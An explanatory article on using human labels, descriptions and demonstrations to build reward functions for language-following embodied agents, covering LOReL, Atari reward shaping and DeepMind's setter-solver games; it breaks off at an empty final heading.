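# Human annotation of goal achievement for training embodied language agents

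## People as the source of reward for agents that follow language

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a world and acts in it through a physical or simulated body. Many researchers train such agents to follow instructions in ordinary language, and the training needs a signal that separates success from failure. Often a programmer writes a rule that produces this signal. In human annotation of goal achievement, people instead watch what the agent did and label whether it achieved the goal. A network trained on their labels can then score the many attempts that nobody has time to watch.

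Even ordinary requests are hard to score with programmed rules. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you." The speaker could also have said "leave the mug by me" or "put that here", and a scoring program has to treat all of these as the same request. The listener can comply in many ways, such as sliding the cup along the table or walking round with it, and can fail in at least as many. The colour of the cup should not affect the score. "Near" is also hard to define. If a programmer set the limit at one metre, a cup 90 centimetres away on the other side of a wall would count as near, but a cup 110 centimetres away at the far end of the speaker's sofa would not.

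Shorter instructions have the same problem. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a programmer must decide how high an object has to go to count as lifted, and how far that height should depend on the object. A question such as "what are you looking at right now" is even harder to score, because nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. Some instructions also leave the target open. In an interaction recorded for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), one person asked another to lift the object next to the magenta table, presumably meaning a red toy aeroplane. The other player lifted a blue keyboard, which was also near the table. The researchers counted this as a success, but a program that had stored the aeroplane as the target would have counted it as a failure.

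Programs can judge success in narrow cases, where the wording is fixed and the simulator exposes the position of every object. The DeepMind group wrote six such tests, with instructions like "Put the X near the Y", as a quick check on its agents. When people played the same tests, their scores were good but imperfect, and the researchers observed that the players' sense of having finished did not always match the programmed definition. Hand-written rewards also take effort. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) cite a Lego-stacking task that needed five reward terms with different weights, and they warn that such hand-tuning can teach an agent behaviour that nobody wanted. The DeepMind group gave up on programmed rewards for open-ended interaction. It explains in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that the possible interactions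 are too many and too unpredictable, and that what satisfies a speaker is often ambiguous or subjective.

### Reward and the goal-achievement function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over an episode, which is one stretch of behaviour from a starting state to an end. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Somebody outside the agent has to supply the function that computes the rewards. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent traditionally has no access to this function and sees only the rewards for what it has actually done.

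For an agent that follows language, the reward must also depend on the sentence. Setting the cup down near the speaker is right after one instruction and wrong after another. In their survey Colas and colleagues therefore define a goal as a pair. One half is a compact representation of the goal, which for a sentence is usually a list of numbers that a network computes from the words. The other half is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. When the goal is a sentence, this function can take the form of a yes-or-no classifier. Write τ for the behaviour in an episode and g for the sentence. Then

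R(τ, g) = 1 if the behaviour τ fulfils the sentence g, and R(τ, g) = 0 if it does not.

The function takes the whole behaviour as input because the final state does not always show whether the agent followed the instruction. If the instruction was to open the yellow door after a purple one, the final state shows two open doors but not which was opened first. The final state is enough when the instruction only specifies where a cup should be.

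R defines what counts as achieving g. It is separate from the agent's policy, which chooses the next action from the current situation and the goal. Because the policy is trained on rewards from R, it also learns R's errors. For example, if R counts a cup on the far side of the wall as a success, the agent gets no extra reward for learning to walk around the wall.

### Learning the function from a describer

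Some agents have no instructor and instead set their own goals and practise them. Researchers call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Nobody gives such an agent a reward, so it needs its own reward function R. If its goals are sentences, it has to learn R from someone who already knows what the sentences mean. This person, called the describer, states in language what the agent has just done.

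Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, illustrate the mechanism with the sentence "you grasped a red rose". The agent turns the sentence into a goal and will try to grasp red roses again. It also stores the sentence with the episode as a training example for which R is 1. Once the network has learned from enough of these pairs, it can score new episodes without a describer. The agent can then practise by itself, even on new sentences it has composed from familiar words. Sigaud and colleagues defend using descriptions instead of instructions by pointing out that parents often teach language by talking about what a child is doing.

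A description can also turn a failed attempt into a successful example of a different goal. Chan and colleagues consider a video game agent that is given the goal "Go to the armor" but arrives at a blue torch. The episode earns no reward under that goal, but it becomes a success when the describer supplies "Go to blue torch". Other descriptions may fit the same ending, for instance that the agent has reached the largest blue object.

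Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an autotelic agent called IMAGINE that learns from descriptions in this way. The describer was a program with access to the simulator's true state, so its descriptions were exact, unlimited and free. A year earlier, Chan and colleagues had also used a program to generate descriptions from a game's internal state, though they wrote that a human could look at a state and describe the goal in words.

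A describer of this kind is a scripted scoring rule in another form. To list every true sentence about an episode, the program has to compute R(τ, g) for each sentence g in its repertoire, so a programmer must first write down the conditions under which each sentence is true. That is manageable in a small world with a simple grammar. But a programmer who cannot say when a cup is near the speaker cannot write a program that describes it as near. For sentences like that one, the knowledge has to come from people, whether they label the agent's behaviour themselves or a model learns from what they have said elsewhere.

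### Three labels for one episode

Developers of language models commonly collect human judgements by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Abramson and colleagues argue that this method suits embodied agents less well. Two open-ended episodes may have different rooms, dialogue and tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Once a robot has moved objects around, putting them back for a second attempt is also tedious. A person can instead label a single episode with a description, a verdict or a progress mark.

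In their guidance to raters, Abramson and colleagues use the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Suppose an agent given this instruction picks up the orange duck, carries it into the bedroom, puts it on the bed and stops.

A person describing the attempt might write "you put the orange duck on the bed". This names a goal that the agent did reach, so the learner now has a sentence g′ for which R(τ, g′) = 1, even though the attempt failed. Descriptions suit autotelic agents because they don't require a prior instruction. Colas and colleagues also argue, in their paper on IMAGINE, that feedback after the fact is easier for people to give, especially when nobody knows in advance what the agent might bring about. The description doesn't mention the shelf, so the learner has to infer that the duck is not there, and such inferences are risky when the describer is a person.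 IMAGINE's program by default produced every valid sentence, so the agent could safely treat a known sentence that it had not heard as false for that episode. A person who writes only the sentence about the bed leaves out "you picked up a duck" and "you went into the bedroom", which are also true, so a learner that counted them as false would train R on incorrect labels.

A verdict is a rater's success-or-failure label for an episode, given the instruction. Here the rater watches the recording and marks a failure, so R(τ, g) = 0 for the exact instruction the agent was given. Of the three labels, the verdict most directly measures whether the agent did what it was told, but it provides little other information. An agent that stood still for the whole episode would get the same 0 as this one, which found the right object and took it to the right room. The label also doesn't show that the agent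 achieved something else worth learning from. Because the rater has to judge the episode against a goal, an autotelic agent would have to show the rater which goal it had chosen.

Raters attach progress marks to particular moments in an episode. Following the guidance, a rater would place a positive mark when the agent picks up the duck, another when it enters the bedroom, and a negative one when it puts the duck on the bed. These marks identify which part of the behaviour to keep and where things went wrong, but they do not give the value of R. Two positives and one negative might suggest that the episode went fairly well on balance, even though the duck is not on the shelf.

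Marks also depend on whether the rater can recognise progress as it happens. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that people may favour judgements about the present moment, and that their method treats every mark as equally important. An agent trained this way may hesitate to take a step that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when the step is the only route to the goal. In the duck example, the guidance lists picking up any object other than the orange duck as a negative event. If the shelf were full, the agent would first have to take something off it, and a rater who followed the list literally would mark that as a mistake.

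### Volume, consistency and cost

Whether people can replace a programmed describer or reward depends on how many labels training needs, how consistently people give them, and how much the labels cost.

The number matters because a program can check every episode against every sentence it was written to handle, while people can label only a sample. A network then has to extend R from the sample to other phrasings and behaviours. The sample also goes out of date. People judge the behaviour of the agent they are watching, and Abramson and colleagues note that a reward model built on such judgements is useful only for similar behaviour. As the agent changes, its developers have to collect more labels.

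The program is more consistent than human raters because the one-metre rule always gives the same answer, even when that answer is clearly wrong. Two people may disagree about whether a cup is near without either being careless, or one of them may click the wrong button. Both cases appear in the data as an episode with a 1 from one rater and a 0 from the other. More labels help average out random slips, but they don't correct a mistake that most raters share.

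The cost of labeling is mostly people's time, and the three labels require it in different ways. Annotators have to compose a description, make a single choice for a verdict once they have seen enough, and stay attentive throughout the episode to mark progress. The DeepMind group considered having people reward an untrained agent directly and concluded that this would be feasible only if the interactions could happen at enormous scale and fast enough. Having a second rater label every episode reveals disagreements, but on a fixed budget it roughly halves the number of episodes that get any label.

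## Turning people's descriptions of behaviour into a reward

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained the goal-achievement function R on crowd workers' descriptions of what a robot arm had done in each recording. Their method is called LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), where "offline" means that the system learns from existing recordings. A network learns from the descriptions to recognise when a change in the scene fulfils an instruction.

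### From a recorded clip to training examples

The recordings were 3,000 episodes of 50 time steps each from another project, in which a robot arm practised at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. The arm was still learning to open the drawers, move objects and insert plugs, so the recordings mix useful behaviour with nearly random movement. An agent trained to copy them would also copy the failures. LOReL can use such recordings because it relies only on what changed between the start and end of an episode, regardless of how well the arm moved.

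Nair and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The annotators watched a video of each episode and summed up the robot's behaviour in one sentence, phrased as a command. The guidelines allowed only commands that the robot had completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, for example, a suitable sentence was "Grasp next to the marker". An annotator who saw no completed task could write "Do nothing" or "Wave the arm in the air". The researchers collected two sentences per episode, 6,000 in total, of which 1,699 were distinct. They then dropped every episode in which, according to the annotators, the robot did nothing or its behaviour was unclear, which left 1,600 episodes.

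A classifier, R_θ(s₀, s, g) with weights θ, learns from these sentences. It takes the first image s₀, the current image s and the sentence g, and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the change from s₀ to s fulfils g. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, first converts the sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The classifier needs the first image because a drawer that is open now may have been open all along. But two images do not show what happened between them, so LOReL cannot learn instructions about the manner or path of a movement, such as closing a drawer slowly.

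A classifier needs examples of both answers, and the annotators supplied only sentences that were supposed to be true. The positive examples follow directly from their work. The first and last image of a clip, together with its sentence, get the target 1. To obtain more of them, Nair and colleagues also use images close to the two ends. In a clip of length T, the images at times i and j form a positive example if

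i ≤ αT and j ≥ (1 − α)T.

On the real robot they set α to 0.25, so the earlier image can come from anywhere in the first quarter of the clip and the later one from anywhere in the last quarter. In a 50-step clip this gives about 170 pairs instead of one. Some of these pairs are wrong, for instance when the later image still shows the drawer shut because it opens only in the final few steps.

A program makes the negative examples, whose target is 0, in two ways. It either pairs a sentence with images from a clip that has a different sentence, or keeps a clip's own sentence and swaps the two images, so that an opening drawer appears to close. The swapped pairs discourage the classifier from giving a high score whenever a drawer is in view.

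Training then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −E₊[log R_θ(s, s′, g)] − E₋[log(1 − R_θ(s, s′, g))],

where s and s′ are the earlier and later image, and E₊ and E₋ are averages over the positive and negative examples. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus signs, which would make it a quantity to maximise.) With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 on a positive example and 2.3 on a negative one.

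Suppose one clip shows the arm pulling the left drawer open, and the annotator wrote "open the left drawer". The images of the closed and then open drawer go into training with this sentence and the target 1. The same images in reverse order go in with the target 0. For another negative example, the program pairs the sentence with images from a clip labelled "reach the stapler". These targets are all correct. Next the program picks a clip in which the left drawer also opens, but whose annotator wrote "open left drawer". Because the two sentences differ by a word, the program sets the target to 0. A classifier that correctly outputs 0.9 for this pair then incurs a high loss, and training lowers its score.

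These are the two most frequent sentences in the filtered dataset, with 140 and 101 occurrences. The remaining episodes have at most 3,200 sentences in total. If the program samples evenly, at least 3% of the images it takes from other clips as negative examples for "open the left drawer" come from this one paraphrase. Nair and colleagues expected such errors and found that the classifier learned a usable reward anyway. Correct negative examples are much more common, and the positive examples raise the score again.

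### Acting on the learned reward

To choose actions, LOReL uses a second network, which predicts how the camera images would change if the robot carried out a given sequence of actions. This network trains without sentences, so it can use every recording, including those the annotators found unclear.

On the real robot, the planning program starts with 48 sequences of five actions. The second network predicts the final image of each sequence, and the classifier scores how well the change from s₀ to that image matches the instruction. The program then samples new sequences around the highest-scoring ones. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence and the program plans again from the current camera images, for 30 steps in total. s₀ is always the image from the start of the trial, even after replanning. LOReL doesn't train a separate policy, though Nair and colleagues point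 out that other offline reinforcement learning methods could use the same reward.

The researchers tested five instructions with ten trials each. A human supervisor judged success by fairly lenient standards. A drawer started slightly open and had to move one inch, and any movement of the stapler counted as success. They also tested versions trained without the swapped images, without filtering the episodes, and without the extra positive pairs from inside the clips.

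| Instruction | Full LOReL | No swapped images | No filtering | No extra positive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 26% | 32% |

Ten trials are too few to compare single tasks with confidence, since a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80% could plausibly produce five successes. The averages cover fifty trials each and differ by a lot. Filtering had the largest effect. Nair and colleagues explain that annotators often wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure, which made those labels especially unreliable. The swapped images made no difference to reaching but a large difference to the drawers and the stapler. The stapler result is a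 little odd. A stapler that has moved looks moved in either order of the images, so the swapped pairs for that instruction have the wrong target, yet they still seem to have helped.

The researchers compared LOReL with other methods only in simulation, where a program wrote the labels. A simulated arm took random actions for 50,000 episodes. The program compared the positions of a drawer, a tap and two mugs before and after each episode and wrote phrases such as "turn the faucet right". LOReL then succeeded in 56% of trials across six tasks. Nair and colleagues report that it beat behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to reproduce the recorded actions, by more than 25%, and the better of two methods that plan towards a picture of the goal by about 30%. Skilled demonstrations would probably narrow the margin over cloning, because random actions are poor examples to copy. When the planner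 compared pictures pixel by pixel, the robot tried to match the arm's position in the goal picture and left the objects alone. On the real robot, with sentences written by people, the researchers compared LOReL only with reduced versions of itself.

In one simulated test, nine volunteers rephrased the six commands creatively, for example as "Spin nozzle left" for turning the tap. Success fell from 56% to 46%. When the researchers trained the language part from scratch instead of using DistilBERT, it fell from 40% to 21%. A classifier trained on a program's sentences can therefore cope with much of the variety in how people speak, provided that it starts from a pretrained language model. This helps with "mug" and "cup" but not with "near", because the volunteers only reworded tasks that the program could already score.

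### What annotators are asked to write

LOReL's annotators reported what the robot had done, phrased as a command. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked for advice instead. They cut 20 recordings of people playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 overlapping three-second clips. For each clip, three Mechanical Turk workers had to imagine that a friend was playing and write what they would tell the friend "so that they play the game as shown".

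A report of what happened can mention an accident that nobody would have ordered. Advice can include things that no recording shows. For example, one worker in the Atari study wrote "go left watch the trap and move on", but the clip cannot show whether the player watched the trap. An adviser may also skip steps that a sensible friend would take anyway. Reports are therefore safer for a classifier that has to decide whether something happened, though advice is closer to what people will later say to the agent.

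Goyal and colleagues used the sentences for a more modest purpose than LOReL does. Their network does not see the screen. Its input is the share of time that the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions, and it estimates whether this mixture fits the sentence. Its positive examples pair a sentence with actions from its own clip. For the negative ones, the researchers substitute a random sentence from elsewhere or a random mixture of actions. While an agent plays, φₜ is the estimated probability that its actions so far fit the instruction, minus the probability that they do not. At each step the agent receives

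γφₜ − φₜ₋₁

in addition to the game's own reward for reaching the target, where γ is the discount factor. Roughly, it gains when its latest action improves the fit.

On 15 tasks, agents with this extra reward averaged 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, against 903 without it. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one. Because the game still defines success, Goyal and colleagues could prove that any policy optimal without the extra reward remains optimal with it. A bad description may therefore slow the agent down, but it cannot change the goal. LOReL lacks this protection because its planner maximises only the classifier's score.

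Other annotation projects labelled recordings of robots steered by people. Nair and colleagues name work by Corey Lynch and Pierre Sermanet as the closest to their own. There, operators moved a simulated robot freely, without set tasks, and crowd workers later labelled random windows of this "play". The method needed labels for less than 1% of the data. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) describes two drawbacks of random windows. A window may contain nothing worth describing, and its length must be set in advance.

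In their own project at Google, Lynch and colleagues let the annotators choose which behaviours to label. Operators pushed coloured blocks around a table for about ten minutes at a time. An annotator watched the whole video, picked 24 behaviours, marked where each began and ended, and wrote a command for each. Half of the behaviours had to be short and half of medium length, but the annotators decided what counted as short or medium.

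The researchers compared the two approaches on part of their data. With random windows, 16% of the labels combined several actions in one sentence, and 47% were directed at an object or location. When annotators picked the behaviours, the figures were under 1% and 83%, almost the same as for the commands people gave the robot in real tests (under 1% and 84%). This is good evidence that annotators who set the boundaries themselves write sentences like the commands a robot will later be given. The figures don't measure how many of the sentences are true of their clips.

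The training data consisted of 299,000 labelled clips from 64 annotators. The clips averaged 5.8 seconds and covered 488 of the 2,700 recorded hours, or 18%. Lynch and colleagues were surprised that annotation delayed the project more than operating the robots did, although they had sixteen annotators for every robot. The quota also explains some of the gap between recorded and labelled hours. Twenty-four clips of average length cover less than two and a half minutes of a ten-minute video, so even complete annotation would leave most of the recording unlabelled. The annotators presumably skipped the duller stretches.

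| | Goyal and colleagues | Nair and colleagues | Lynch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators wrote | Advice that would lead a friend to play as in the clip | A command that the robot had completed | Commands for 24 behaviours of their choice |
| Volume | 2,708 clips, three workers each | 3,000 episodes, two sentences each | 299,000 clips |
| Share labelled | All clips from 20 recordings | All episodes | 18% of recorded hours |
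| Checks | Researchers read the answers and removed suspicious sets | Researchers removed inactive and unclear episodes | Researchers compared the style of labels with test commands |

Lynch and colleagues trained their robot by behavioural cloning, so they did not turn the sentences into a reward. The robot learned to reproduce what the operator had done in clips with similar descriptions. It carried out an estimated 93.5% of the commands in the training set, based on ten trials of each of 20 randomly chosen sentences. That would be hard to achieve if a large share of the sentences were wrong. A classifier like LOReL's could train on the same pairs of clips and sentences.

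### How consistent the descriptions are

Consistency is harder to measure for descriptions than for success-or-failure verdicts, because two different descriptions of an episode can both be right. Nair and colleagues collected two sentences for every episode but do not report how often the pair meant the same thing. Their counts show how much the wording varies. In the filtered data, the annotators wrote "reach the stapler" 93 times, "reach for the stapler" 34 times and "reach to the stapler" 32 times. Before filtering, there were 28 distinct sentences for every 100 collected. The training data of Lynch and colleagues had 29 per 100, even though the robot was different and the collection was fifty times as large.

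Examples in the guidelines seem to make people's wording more alike. The guidelines for LOReL included "Open the left drawer", "Insert the plug into the socket" and "Grasp next to the marker", and all three are among the 25 most frequent sentences. The last one appears 25 times, and "grasp next to the stapler" another 21. People would be unlikely to choose this wording so often without the example. Annotators may also look for the events in the examples and overlook others.

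A pretrained language model can handle much of the variation in wording, but differences in detail cause more trouble. The desk had two drawers, yet 55 sentences say only "open the drawer". A clip of the left drawer opening fits that sentence, but LOReL's program uses it as a negative example if the clip's annotator mentioned the left side. The clip also fits "reach the left drawer", because the arm has to reach the drawer to open it, but the program treats that sentence the same way. LOReL thus treats unstated descriptions as false, as IMAGINE's agent did, although LOReL's annotators wrote only one sentence each.

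Some sentences describe events that the classifier cannot detect. The annotators wrote "open and close the drawer" 28 times and "open and close the left drawer" 25 times. The drawer ends up where it started, so the first and last images may look the same as in a clip where the arm never touched it.

The Atari experiments show that leaving a step out of a description can make the reward less useful. On one task the agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two workers mentioned the ladder, but the third wrote "move to the left and go under the skulls". With that instruction, the more the agent moved down, the lower the extra reward tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.63), although the task required it to go down. Goyal and colleagues found significantly faster learning with the two complete descriptions and no significant difference with the third.

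They traced another failure to the word "jump", which workers tended to use for all three of the game's jumping actions (on the spot, to the left and to the right). The network linked the word to the wrong actions, and on one task the agent learned more slowly with the extra reward than without any language.

Filtering catches only some of these problems. In the Atari study, each worker described six clips, and the researchers read the six answers together. They discarded the whole set if it contained a generic remark such as "Good game!" or if all six answers were nearly identical. This removed about 15% of some 8,100 sentences and left 6,870. The researchers did not check whether the remaining sentences matched their clips. A random sample of 20 includes "wait" and "ladder dwon and running this away". Agents still learned faster on average, but they also had the game's own reward to correct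 them.

Nair and colleagues removed a much larger share, 47% of all episodes, and the table of robot results shows how much that helped. One drawback, which the five tasks would not reveal, is that the filter removes most of the clips in which the robot achieved nothing, so the classifier sees few examples of an unchanged scene. Its negative examples are mostly clips of other tasks and of tasks in reverse.

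### Recent measurements of robot datasets

In many newer datasets, operators repeat a fixed list of tasks and every repetition gets the same command, so the labels are consistent but narrow. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted 577 distinct commands in RT-1, a widely used collection of kitchen tasks, which use only 49 different words. Language Table, the dataset that grew out of *Interactive Language*, has 127,370 distinct commands and 928 words. Asking people to describe what they see evidently produces far more varied sentences, even when the scene is a board with eight blocks.

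Wanna and colleagues also report that fewer than 2% of the commands in these robot datasets have unique wording. For Language Table, that percentage is a poor measure of how often annotators repeated themselves, because it is based on a count of seven million sentences and the dataset has only about 600,000 labelled clips. More usefully, they found that negations and conditions are almost absent from all the robot datasets they examined. A reward model trained on such sentences would have few examples from which to learn what phrases like "without touching the cup" mean. Descriptions written after the fact are unlikely to fill this gap, because people seldom mention what a robot did not do.

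Other datasets have missing or useless labels. In the version of the Bridge dataset that *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) uses, 14,532 of 53,192 robot episodes (27%) have no instruction. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes another dataset with only 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, and crowd-sourced recordings whose only label is something like "Test run". Its developers used a vision-language model, which is a network pretrained on images together with text, to rewrite the labels. However, in *InstructVLA* (2025), GPT-4o, another vision-language model, described robot behaviour noticeably worse than humans did when it had only three images.

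Wrong descriptions are harder to count than missing ones, because somebody has to watch the video. *ManipBench* (2025) sampled 450 successful episodes from the second version of Bridge and excluded 51 of them (11%), either because the description did not match the video or because the task was not picking up and placing an object. The paper does not separate the two reasons, so mismatches must account for less than 11% of the sample, possibly much less. The sample contained no failed episodes, where annotators are probably more likely to describe the intended task instead of what happened.

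People may also disagree about whether a description is acceptable. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers judged computer-written labels for a two-armed robot. Of 457 labels describing what an arm was doing, all three accepted 57%, all three rejected 4%, and they split on the other 39%. Folding clothes was especially difficult because the hands stay in contact with the cloth and make many small adjustments that fit several descriptions. Although the labels were machine-written, the reviewers' disagreement suggests that there is often no single correct description.

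*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method for finding wrong labels. It targets episodes in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction names something else, for example "Place bottle in box" when the robot only picks the bottle up. Filters for failed or clumsy behaviour miss these episodes. The method compares each episode with similar ones, separately for each camera and for the robot's own movement data. If the combined evidence favours a different label, the method flags the episode and proposes that label.

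The experiments replaced 30% of the labels with wrong ones, so they do not show how common such errors are in practice. On 2,980 real demonstrations with bottles and mugs, the proposed label was right for 97.9% of the errors that the method found. But the method requires a fixed list of tasks with several episodes for each, which free descriptions do not provide. To apply it to the 299,000 clips of Lynch and colleagues, someone would first have to work out which of the 87,000 different sentences mean the same thing.

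## The setter and solver games, and why imitation came first

In the robot projects described so far, people watched a recording and then described what had happened. In DeepMind's games, one player, the setter, first types an instruction or a question, and another, the solver, then carries it out or answers it. DeepMind recorded several hundred thousand of these games and trained its agents to imitate the players before it used any rater's judgement as a reward.

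*SIMA 2* (2025), a report on a later DeepMind agent for video games, gives a reason for having the instruction come before the actions. When players annotate their own recordings afterwards, what they write has no causal link to what they intended while playing. A setter's instruction always comes before the solver's actions. The solver also has to interpret it, so if the setter asks for a cup near the table, the recording shows what one person took "near" to mean, and no programmer has to define the word.

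### The games and the recordings

The first games took place in the Playroom, a simulated room with toys and furniture that a program rearranged for every episode. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". There were 24 prompts and up to ten modifiers. The setter walked around to see what the room contained and then typed a suitable instruction, such as "lift the yellow duck on the table".

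The setter watches the solver and presses a key to end the episode when the solver has done what the setter asked or clearly won't manage to. Otherwise the episode ends after two minutes. The key press therefore does not separate successes from failures, so the group had to collect judgments of success from raters later.

The players were contractors paid by the hour. Setters and solvers sat apart so that they could communicate only through the game's chat window. Players swapped roles every half hour and changed partners every hour.

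*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* moved the games to the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms. Episodes there last five minutes, long enough for about four instructions.

| | Playroom (2020) | Playhouse (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Length of an episode | 55 seconds on average, at most 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Distinct setter instructions | 320,144 | 778,808 |
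| Total play time | About 1.1 years | 2.94 years |

The Playroom paper reports roughly two years of interaction, but multiplying the number of episodes by their average length gives 1.1 years, so the paper presumably counts both players' time. The Playhouse dataset is almost three times as large as the Playroom dataset in elapsed time.

There are 52 distinct setter utterances for every 100 Playroom episodes, nearly twice the rate in the robot descriptions from Nair and colleagues or Lynch and colleagues. The modifiers and the changes in the room probably explain much of this variety. The group had considered letting people play without prompts, but expected them to settle into a few habits and to skip simple exchanges, such as naming an object, that an agent needs to learn from. Fixed scripts would have required the researchers to think of everything in advance. In the Playhouse, setters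 could also make up their own tasks, and one told the solver to "hit the tennis ball off the stool so that it rolls near the clock".

### The argument against starting from human reward

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that starting instead with an untrained agent, and having raters mark its successes as it practised, would waste nearly all of the raters' work. Suppose the raters never make mistakes and the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Then 999 of every 1,000 episodes get the same label. If a rater needs half a minute per episode, finding each success takes more than eight hours on average.

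The paper expresses this limit in terms of information. Let B be the agent's behaviour in an episode and Y the rater's label. Their mutual information I(B; Y) measures how closely differences in the label follow differences in behaviour, and

I(B; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) ≤ H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it before anyone has watched the episode. H(Y | B) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows exactly what the agent did. For an agent with success rate p, the entropy in bits is

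H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success rate | Most information a label can carry | Labels needed to match one label at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |

Real raters would make matters worse when the agent rarely succeeds. If they wrongly marked only 1% of failures as successes, an agent that succeeded 0.1% of the time would get about ten false successes for every real one.

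By the same formula, a label can already carry 0.72 bits when the agent succeeds 20% of the time. The entropy argument therefore supports first training the agent to a basic level by other means, but it gives little reason to delay human feedback until the agent is nearly as good as a person.

The paper's other argument concerns where the agent gets its feedback. It uses a result called the performance difference lemma:

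V(π\*) − V(π) = Σₛ π\*(s) Σₐ [π\*(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a).

Here π is the agent's policy and π\* is a skilled person's. V is the average reward a policy earns, π\*(s) is how often the person is in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a there. The gap in average reward between the two policies depends on what the agent would do in situations where a skilled person spends time. For example, someone who has to put a duck on a shelf will soon be standing at the shelf holding the duck. An untrained agent rarely gets that far, so raters have little chance to correct what it does next. The aim of imitation is for the agent to choose actions exactly as the person does in all those situations. If it did, every term in square brackets would be zero and the gap would disappear.

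### Learning from failed attempts

The argument is strongest against success-or-failure verdicts, because other labels can provide information even when an attempt fails. For example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, then trained a network on their choices to predict a reward. It also judged that having people give rewards directly would take far too much human time for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says that, with comparisons, people may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Since one of two failures can still be the better attempt, a comparison can provide up to one bit of information even if the agent never succeeds.

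A comparison carries one bit only if the rater can see a difference. Someone choosing between two clips of aimless wandering can only guess, so H(Y) and H(Y | B) are both one bit and the label carries no information. The DeepMind group likewise expected comparisons to help an untrained agent somewhat, but thought it would still get stuck for long periods without visible improvement. The 2017 experiments were also easier in that they used Atari games and simulated robots that learned particular behaviours, such as a backflip, while a Playroom agent has to deal with a new instruction in almost every episode. A 2018 follow-up, which the survey also covers, trained the agent on human demonstrations before the comparisons began.

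Descriptions also avoid the problem, since they can be true of a failed attempt. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) trained agents with descriptions as the only feedback. An agent receives a request, such as a route through a house, and tries to follow it. A teacher then describes the route the agent took. Training makes the agent more likely to take that route when given the description as a request. These agents learned faster than agents trained on rewards and performed better in the end. They reached success rates similar to those of agents trained by imitation, but needed about five to nine times as many episodes.

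Early in training, their method takes many of its routes from a separate exploration policy, which can be learned from unlabelled recordings or written as a program that avoids collisions and loops. The agent's own choices gradually take over. If exploration is too unfocused, the teacher mostly describes routes that nobody would request. The teacher in these experiments was a program, but human annotators have had a similar problem, as with the many inactive or unclear robot episodes that Nair and colleagues discarded.

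The choice between descriptions and demonstrations also depends on how much time and money each takes. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) favours descriptions because people without special training can supply them cheaply, whereas demonstrations on a robot are expensive. This advantage is small in the Playroom, where a solver needs only a keyboard and a mouse and took 28 seconds on average to complete a task. An annotator would hardly be faster at watching the recording and writing a sentence. The advantage could be larger on a physical robot, where the DeepMind group acknowledges that collecting the same kind of data might require specialised and expensive hardware.

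Agents built on large pretrained models also start with a higher success rate than is assumed in the argument. *SIMA 2* reports that, without training on recorded actions, a smaller version of Google's Gemini completed 3.2% of the SIMA team's game tasks and a larger one completed 7.0%. At 7%, a verdict can provide up to 0.37 bits of information, about 32 times as much as at 0.1%. The team still began with imitation, mostly of human play, and then used reinforcement learning. Its training worlds still include the Playhouse, and some of its recordings still come from pairs of setters and solvers.

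### How the Playroom agent learned from recordings

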